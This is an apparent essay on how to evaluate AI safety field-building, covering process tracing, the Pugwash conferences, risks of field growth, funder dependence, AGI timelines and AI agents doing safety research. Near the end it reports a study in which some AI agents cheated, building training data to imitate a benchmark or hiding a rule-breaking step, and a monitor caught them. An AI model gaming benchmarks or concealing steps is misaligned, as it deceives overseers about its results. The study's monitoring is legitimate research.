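Nobody seems to have estimated how often field-building succeeds from a random sample of attempts. A precise estimate would also require many cases. If researchers drew 30 attempts at random and 6 had succeeded, the estimated success rate would be 20%, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 39%. To detect a difference between a 20% success rate with support and 10% without it, they would need about 200 fields in each group, and there may not be that many worth comparing.

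Even a rough estimate from 30 cases would be better than relying on the famous ones. A funder who learned that most attempts faded within ten years would have reason to make smaller first grants. But the base rate would measure how often fields become established, not how often they reduce the problem they were set up to solve. Someone would have to judge each established field separately to find that out, and the argument over bioethics suggests that the judges would disagree.

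### Tracing a single decision

Much governance work aims at one decision, such as whether a bill requires companies to test their models. There is no large group of similar decisions to compare, so evaluators often use process tracing, which works much like a detective's investigation:

1. List the possible explanations for the decision, including the explanation that it would have happened anyway.
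2. Before looking, write down what each explanation predicts should be in the record: drafts, dates, emails, minutes and what people remember.
3. Search for all of it, and look as hard for evidence against the favourite explanation as for evidence in its favour.
4. Update confidence according to how much more likely each finding is on one explanation than on the others.

The fourth step is Bayes' rule. The odds on an explanation after a finding equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the finding if the explanation is true divided by the probability of the finding if the explanation is false.

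Suppose a government publishes a bill that requires outside testing of the most powerful AI systems. A policy fellow in the ministry had written a memo proposing this. On explanation A, the ministry would not have included the requirement without such a memo. On explanation B, it would have. An evaluator begins with 30% confidence in A. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| Finding | Probability on A | Probability on B | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in A afterwards |
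|---|---|---|---|---|
| The draft before the memo lacks the requirement, and the next one has it in similar words | 60% | 10% | 6 | 72% |
| An older email shows officials already discussing outside testing | 20% | 60% | 1/3 | 46% |
| The fellow says that her memo was decisive | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 56% |

The matching drafts are strong evidence but not proof, since officials who had already decided on a requirement might have borrowed her wording. Evaluators call evidence a "smoking gun" if it would be very surprising unless the explanation were true. According to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, failing to find a smoking gun weakens an explanation without eliminating it, and evidence strong enough to confirm one explanation and rule out the others is rarely available.

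The fellow's account is weak evidence, because she would probably give it whether or not it was true. If her manager repeats what she told him, that adds almost nothing, because likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when the findings are independent.

The result also depends on guesses. If the ratio for the matching drafts should be 3 instead of 6, the final confidence in A falls from 56% to 39%. Writing the guesses down at least lets a sceptic say which one she rejects.

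A funder of the fellowship would also want to know whether someone else would have written a similar memo if the fellow hadn't been there. If there is a 40% chance that nobody would have, the probability that the fellowship made the difference is 0.56 × 0.4, or about 22%.

Evaluators disagree about whether to attempt this last step. IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a short guide from a research institute on environment and development, warns that the method can show how a cause produced an effect but can't estimate a programme's net effect. CECAN's *Clearing the Fog* (2016), which cites IIED's use of the method in Uganda, suggests that evaluators of policy work focus instead on whether a clearly defined process of change took place. That focus is reasonable when a charity only wants to know whether its story is true. But a funder deciding whether to pay for another fellow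 still has to guess at the 40%, and to do that she would need to find out what other officials and applicants were doing at the time, which the story of the successful memo can't tell her.

### The Pugwash conferences and two treaties

The best-known test case for such influence in arms control is the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from rival countries have met since 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons informally. The historian Paul Rubinson reviewed the literature on them with support from Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, thought the review made a fairly strong case that the conferences had moved politics towards cooperation and disarmament. The review cites people deeply involved in negotiating the 1963 treaty on nuclear tests and the 1972 treaty on missile defence who credited Pugwash directly. Mikhail Gorbachev also told Joseph Rotblat,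 the group's co-founder, that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons.

Other writers are more restrained. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in a book about Pugwash, call its impact on world politics "modest". Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, cite its impact in many countries as one reason to study it.

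Praise from participants is weak evidence of influence, like the fellow's opinion of her own memo. In a 1972 draft report, the Soviet physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov credited Pugwash proposals with six international agreements. He was a leading member of Pugwash, so he might well have written this whether or not it was true. The negotiators' statements are better evidence because the negotiators had less reason to share the credit.

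One claim about the 1963 treaty is specific enough to check. British Pugwash (2025) says that American and Russian scientists at a 1962 meeting developed the idea of the "black box", a sealed container of instruments that would monitor seismic activity remotely, and that this meeting and the talks that followed influenced the treaty. The treaty's terms don't suggest that the idea shaped them directly, because seismic monitoring is mainly useful for detecting underground tests, which the treaty still allowed. The treaty therefore didn't need the black box, though the idea may have kept negotiators talking or made some agreement seem possible.

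The case for the 1972 treaty is stronger. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues for it in *Unarmed Forces*. American scientists had come to believe that missile defences were dangerous, because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences and would be more tempted to strike first in a crisis. On Evangelista's account, they persuaded Soviet scientists at Pugwash and related meetings, and these scientists persuaded their leaders. Each step predicts something that historians should be able to find:

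| Prediction | What historians have found |
|---|---|
| Soviet scientists changed their minds after meeting the Americans | The head of the Soviet group was sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year, after further meetings |
| These scientists could reach Soviet leaders | Several had personal or institutional ties to them |
| They put the argument to the leaders | Very little direct evidence |
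| The leaders accepted the argument | They used it in public and with American officials |

The first two findings make it likely that Pugwash changed some scientists' minds and that those scientists had access to power. The last finding is weaker than it looks, because Soviet leaders also wanted an arms agreement to improve relations with the United States, and they may have decided by then that missile defence didn't work. In that case they would have given up little by signing, and might have used the Americans' argument because the Americans liked it. On the available evidence, this explanation seems about as plausible as Evangelista's.

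The missing third step shouldn't count heavily against him. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, lists the conferences' privacy and the lack of an institutional archive among the obstacles to research, and Soviet policymaking was secret too. If historians had only a 10% chance of finding a record of such an appeal when one had happened, finding none should lower someone's confidence that it happened from 50% to only about 47%. But the gap also keeps confidence from rising very far. TASO's *Process tracing*, a briefing from a British centre for evidence on higher education, distinguishes contrary evidence, which counts against an explanation, from unavailable evidence, which limits how sure anyone can be that the explanation is true.

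In 1963 the American branch estimated that it needed $50,000 a year (about $500,000 in 2019 money), and in most years it managed on roughly half that. If there is even a modest chance that the conferences brought about a treaty between the superpowers, they were probably a bargain. Karnofsky suggests such opportunities may be rarer now, because philanthropists give far more than they did in the 1960s. He expects leading scientists would have little trouble raising that much for similar meetings today.

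Pugwash is also famous because people think it succeeded, and nobody knows how many similar dialogues have been forgotten. If Pugwash had a 50% chance of having been decisive in securing a treaty, and 39 similar projects achieved nothing, the average chance across all 40 was 1 in 80. The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, notes that evidence of foundations' successful influence on policy is often fragmentary and that thorough evaluations are scarce.

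### Tracing an AI institute back to fellowships

Evaluators could use the same approach for the UK's AI Security Institute, which didn't exist in 2022 and had about 50 technical safety researchers in Stephen McAleese's 2025 count. His count doesn't include where they trained or who else wanted their jobs. Christopher Clay's study covers only fellowship alumni, so it can't show what share of any institute's staff they make up.

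An evaluator should start with the institute's full staff list, because starting with successful alumni would leave out the colleagues who got there without help. For each person, she would record any fellowships or courses, then ask the person and the employer what would probably have happened otherwise. Suppose 20 of the 50 had done a fellowship. If 14 of those would have been working in AI safety anyway, and the institute had an almost equally good runner-up for 4 of the other 6, the fellowships supplied only 2 researchers whom it would otherwise have lacked. They might also have made some of the 14 better or brought them in sooner. (These numbers are invented too.)

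Who staffed the institute is a separate question from why it was created. Ministers might have set it up because ChatGPT alarmed them, in which case fellowships had no effect on whether it exists but may have had a large effect on its quality. Or they might have acted because advisers with a background in AI safety had a plan ready, much as bioethicists had ideas ready when American courts and commissions needed them. If the advisers mattered, the record should show that their proposals came before the public alarm, and that the government's plans resemble those proposals in ways an alarmed minister wouldn't have thought of. If alarm was enough, the record should show officials with no link to the field proposing something similar.

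The European AI Office and the American institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation both opened after 2022 as well, and they allow a rough comparison, as Europe did for bioethics. If fellowships were essential, institutes with fewer fellowship alumni should have had more trouble filling technical posts or done noticeably different work. A clear lack of any such pattern would count against the fellowships' claims, though the comparison couldn't settle the matter because the three institutes also differ in pay, legal powers and political support.

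For an AI law, the evaluator would look at successive drafts, consultation responses and officials' emails. But people delete emails and change jobs, and their memories soon change to fit the outcome. A policy fellowship could make the evaluation much easier by keeping a dated record of what its fellows proposed, to whom, and how likely they thought the government was to do it anyway. Fellows would have to estimate that likelihood before the decision, because afterwards they might understate it to take credit for a success.

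## Arguments that a larger field could fail to help or do harm

A field can grow, and its researchers can become more skilled, without making a catastrophe less likely. Some critics think building up the AI safety field has made one more likely. In an appendix to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal accepts that field-building can do harm by misrepresenting key ideas to the public, alienating people who would have been sympathetic, or empowering people who make the field worse. She mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective altruist donor who went to prison for fraud, as one substantial negative. Her best guess is that the good has clearly outweighed the harm, but this is an overall judgement, and she leaves aside most of the arguments against it.

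### Research that speeds up AI

Safety research can make AI more powerful or more profitable. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that people rate highly. Researchers meant it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview from January 2026, Ryan Kidd of MATS goes as far as to say that "all safety work is capabilities work". (Capabilities work is research that makes AI systems more powerful.)

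Kidd is undecided about whether RLHF sped up AI unnecessarily. He thinks someone else would soon have developed it, and that the chatbot boom also drew people into safety research and gave them better models to study. Safety researchers deserve less blame for RLHF if others would soon have developed it, just as a fellowship deserves less credit for careers its fellows would have had anyway. If RLHF would otherwise have arrived a year later, safety researchers brought forward both the boom and their own field's growth by a year. Kidd doubts that an extra year or two would have helped much, because the field was then so small.

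A larger criticism is that field-building did harm by helping to create or fund AI companies. One commenter on Bergal's post argued that earlier field-building led, loosely speaking, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that if they count, its overall effect has probably been strongly negative. A commenter on *What just happened?*, a retrospective on AI alignment, cited writers who think Open Philanthropy made the situation worse by funding OpenAI.

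Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, answered the first charge by arguing that anyone who counts the harms this broadly must count the benefits just as broadly, including a long public record of taking the danger seriously. He still finds it plausible that the net effect is negative. Bergal agrees about counting the benefits, and thinks that without the movement the world would be facing the same risks with less awareness of them. She adds that field-building will speed up AI less in future than it did in the past, because so many other people now invest in AI. This last point is the most useful to a funder because it doesn't depend on how history would have gone without OpenAI.

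### How many alumni work on capabilities

Another commenter on Bergal's post defended MATS with hypothetical numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a programme that sends 500 people into each group changes the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1.

The ratio does not account for how extra capabilities researchers bring dangerous systems closer. Suppose such systems are ten years away and progress is proportional to the number of capabilities researchers. The extra 500 then bring the systems forward by about six months. In the remaining nine and a half years, 1,500 safety researchers do about 14,300 years of work, compared with 10,000 years without the programme. The programme increases the total amount of safety work as long as the new safety researchers are more than a tenth as productive as the existing ones.

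Governments would also have six months less to prepare, and the calculation assumes that the safety research helps. A commenter in the same thread worries that current safety methods speed up AI development by making today's models behave well, but will never work on systems far more capable than people. If so, more research on these methods could make things worse.

The share of MATS alumni in capabilities jobs seems to be well below half. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 49% of respondents were working on alignment or control in a job or internship, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working on capabilities. An erratum implies that the 1.4% is one person, since two of the three alumni MATS lists in capabilities jobs answered too late to be included in the statistics. One person in about 70 is compatible with a true share of up to about 7%, even before allowing for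 the 54% of alumni who didn't reply. The capabilities category is also loose. One of the three jobs was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of training a model, while another involved startups meant to improve AI safety.

In a later comment under Bergal's post, someone apparently at MATS says that its alumni work in safety and capabilities roles in a ratio of 8 to 1. At that ratio, 11% of the alumni in these roles would be working on capabilities. Christopher Clay estimates that 4.5% of fellows work at frontier companies outside the safety teams, which falls between the two figures, though all three use different definitions.

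If the ratio is 8 to 1, these jobs make MATS harmful overall only if one capabilities researcher does more than eight times as much harm as one safety researcher does good. The commenter, who has a stake in the answer, guesses that one typical safety researcher makes up for about 100 capabilities researchers, or perhaps 10. Still, the ratio may overstate the harm, because some of those alumni would have worked on capabilities without MATS.

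### Safety jobs inside AI companies

Jobs on the companies' own safety teams are harder to classify. The case for them is that some safety work can't be done anywhere else. MATS, which interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, reports that safety methods used in a commercial model have to reduce harmful answers without making the model less accurate or worse at coding. Outsiders can't study this. Kidd thinks that research on supervising very capable models also needs the newest systems, although much interpretability research doesn't. If a few companies build the dangerous systems, one employee who can change what they release could matter more than an entire outside institute.

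Habryka suggests nearly the opposite test. He thinks the worst field-building sends people to places with incentives to build more powerful AI, and the best sends them to places where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately. A fellowship that advertises its placements at AI companies could fail this test, however good those companies' safety teams are.

Neither side has much evidence about what effect safety staff have at AI companies. An evaluator could ask how often their objections delayed or altered a release, and how many safety staff move to capabilities teams within a few years. MATS found that companies mostly use their own engineers to fill the jobs that build safety into products. So even if those jobs matter most, that is a better argument for persuading engineers already at AI companies than for training more students.

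### Whether growth dilutes the field

A fast-growing field could also lower its standards or run short of mentors. The people MATS interviewed said that a senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before quality suffers, even when there is money to hire more. Many organisations therefore hire only people who need little supervision. MATS describes its report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study.

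These interviews are better evidence of a bottleneck than of dilution. Employers who reject most applicants keep their standards high, and the harm falls on people who trained for jobs they can't get and on whoever paid for the training. MATS has also become more selective. Kidd once put its acceptance rate at about 15%, and by summer 2026 it was about 5.5%.

Standards are more likely to fall when nobody controls who enters a field. One complaint in *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* is that the field has too little contact with universities and too little peer review, which lowers the average quality of posts on sites like LessWrong. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual ecosystem, safety researchers avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. A larger field that checks its work poorly will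 produce more bad work, although growth didn't cause these weaknesses.

A simple model gives the fastest growth that a field can sustain without spreading its mentors more thinly. Suppose each senior researcher trains two juniors at a time, training takes four years, and half of the juniors become senior researchers. The number of senior researchers then doubles every four years, which is growth of 19% a year. By Stephen McAleese's counts, technical headcount grew by about 26% a year between 2022 and 2025. If both rates continued for ten years, the number of people per senior researcher would rise by nearly 80%. (The training figures are invented.)

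Experienced people moving in from industry and universities could ease the shortage, as could newcomers who create places for others. MATS says that about 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups, which would be around 45 of its 446 fellows. But founders still need people who can supervise, so new organisations help only if they bring in or develop mentors.

Researchers could test for dilution directly. A fellowship could randomly assign some mentors two fellows and others four, then compare the later work of both fellows and mentors across the two groups. Researchers could also remove the names and dates from samples of research written in 2022 and 2026 and have the same experts rate both. The samples should include unpublished reports and forum posts, because conference reviewers have already filtered out the weakest papers.

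The field may also be training too many researchers. In *What were mistakes of AI Safety field-building?*, the forum user guneyulasturker (2025) cites the claim that the talent pipeline has become over-optimised for researchers as an example of a common criticism. One reply under Bergal's post says that programmes are now shifting towards policy researchers, operations staff, managers, recruiters and communicators. If the field lacks these people, adding another hundred junior researchers could make the shortage of managers worse even as headcount rises.

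### Dependence on a few funders

MATS says it couldn't run its upcoming programmes without funding from Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's largest field-building grantees also include BlueDot, 80,000 Hours and Constellation. A newcomer can therefore take a course, get career advice, do a fellowship and rent a desk at organisations that Coefficient Giving partly funds. If its grantmakers undervalue a topic, newcomers may not come across it at any of these stages.

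In a discussion that guneyulasturker started in October 2025, Eric Drexler, a nanotechnology advocate who also writes about AI, described what may be a blind spot in the field. He argued that it has adopted a "dangerously narrow frame" by assuming without examination that any very capable AI will resemble an animal, with a single viewpoint and an interest in its own survival. Evolution gave animals these traits, but engineers could organise AI in other ways, some of them much safer, and he says the field has largely neglected these alternatives.

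Drexler doesn't blame funders for the neglect, which could reflect a considered judgement. Kidd discusses replacing a single central agent with many narrow AI services, but expects companies that use agents to make more money and drive such systems out of the market. He describes MATS as something like an index fund that backs many theories at once. But an index fund invests most in what other investors already value, so a programme run that way would tend to reproduce the field's neglect of an unpopular idea.

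Funders also influence what individuals do. guneyulasturker wanted to found an organisation to build the field of AI welfare, which studies whether AI systems have interests that matter morally. The grant application instead led to money from Longview for a career transition, and then to a job at an existing organisation. guneyulasturker thinks this was for the best, and it may have been. But when only a few funders understand a subject, a founder they reject has few other places to apply.

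It's harder to show that dependence on funders affects what people say in public, though the ties are close. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Kidd for The Cognitive Revolution, donates to MATS and has recommended grants to it for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, while MATS sponsors his podcast. He disclosed all this, which lets listeners discount his enthusiasm but doesn't reveal which criticisms other people have withheld. Researchers could survey grantees anonymously about whether they had withheld criticism of a funder in the past year and why.

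Some commenters on Bergal's post expect much more money soon from donors who work at Anthropic. That would make the field less dependent on Good Ventures, but the wealth of many new donors would depend on a company whose products safety researchers are supposed to examine. A funder who wants candid research could give unrestricted grants that last several years, so that grantees can publish unwelcome findings without worrying about their next renewal.

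### When a programme pays off too late

A course for students that produces senior researchers in eight years is worth much less if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, arrives first. Kidd plans around a forecast from the forecasting site Metaculus, with a median date of 2033 and a 20% chance by 2028. Other published forecasts give much later dates. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its median expert expects AGI in 2050, using a demanding definition and assuming AGI arrives this century. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

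The table shows the average number of years that a student and an experienced engineer would each work before AGI, if the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year. The student is ready to do senior work in eight years and then has a 40-year career, while the engineer is ready in one year and has 20 years left.

| Median date for AGI | Experienced engineer | Student |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2.0 years | 0.2 years |
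| 2033 | 7.9 years | 4.5 years |
| 2050 | 15 years | 19 years |

The student is worth more than the engineer only if the median date is later than about 2041. But with a median of 2033, the student still supplies more than half as much work as the engineer. In that case, a programme for students is the better choice if it adds at least 1.8 students for every engineer that the alternative would add for the same money. Students may well be that much easier to recruit, since they have no mortgage to pay or established career to give up.

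Bergal argues that short timelines count mainly against programmes for secondary-school pupils. She has seen many people, including some university students, do useful work less than a year after getting involved. A student who does useful research after one year and senior work after eight is worth more than the table suggests. However, a grantmaker is more likely to hear about the fast starters than about people who took five years or gave up, so the typical delay is probably longer. Programmes could show the typical delay by publishing how long each year's participants took to get their first safety job, and how many never got one.

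She would also like to see events for mid-career professionals in the San Francisco Bay Area. These suit short timelines and the shortage of supervisors, because someone who has managed engineers for ten years needs to learn about AI safety but not how to run a team.

### What headcount measures once AI does research

A field's headcount is a reasonable guide to how much research it can do only while people do most of it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to devise training methods that made models safer, and compared the agents with human researchers. They asked 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. For each kind of failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They trained a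 small model, looked at its score and tried again.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people got one attempt and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. For three of the seven failures, the best human idea was easy to beat because no human idea improved the model's score without damaging its general abilities.

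In a second test, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The human ideas didn't improve the results, which suggests that current agents may not need an expert's guidance on problems of this kind. But people had chosen the failures and the rules, and the agents' success depended on having benchmarks to measure progress. The agents also needed watching, because an automated monitor found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents built training data to imitate a benchmark or hid a step that broke the rules.

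Evidence from AI companies covers more kinds of work but is harder to check. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised this work, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the figure isn't specific to safety research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports results from a test of whether AI can reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later.

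This could mean that most new human researchers will soon add little. A commenter on Bergal's post guessed that half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will permanently lag behind AI at research, and would already give less priority to the earliest stages of recruitment. Another replied that very little of safety workers' impact comes from research anyway, and that they help mostly by getting other people to understand the danger and what could reduce it. The first commenter agreed that the argument about lagging behind AI applies much less to policy and communications.

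The other reading is that people who can direct and check AI's work become more valuable. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, the principle that the slow steps in a process limit the gain from speeding up the others. If checking takes 20% of a project's time and AI does everything else instantly, the project finishes only five times as fast. Doubling the number of checkers would then double the output, while hiring more people to write code would add nothing.

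MATS's interviews support the second reading for now. Interviewees said that experienced engineers notice when AI has written badly designed code, while juniors often accept it, so someone has to rewrite it later. Within two to five years, the interviewees expect less demand for juniors who only carry out technical tasks and more for people with judgement about what to study. This is a problem for the talent pipeline, because people have usually acquired that judgement by doing junior work. If employers stop paying for junior work, fellowships may have to, even when AI could do each task more cheaply.

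This reading may stop holding if AI learns to check its own work reliably. Much of the checking is already automatic where a good benchmark exists, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but without one, someone still has to decide whether a result is relevant to systems more capable than today's. Kidd hopes that AI could compress decades of alignment research into a much shorter period, in which case clarifying long-term problems now would make that work easier to hand over. Labenz objects that letting AI do alignment research is uncomfortably close to letting it improve itself, which would bring back the worry about speeding up capabilities.

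In either case, headcount becomes a poor measure of how much research a field can do. A group of 10 people with 200 AI agents may produce more than a group of 100 with none, and a grant for computing could double the first group's output without adding anyone. A census would then need to record how much AI labour each organisation uses, how many people can spot its errors, and what share of the results they check. If the 10 people can check only 50 of the 1,000 results their agents produce each month, the group produces closer to 50 trustworthy results a month.
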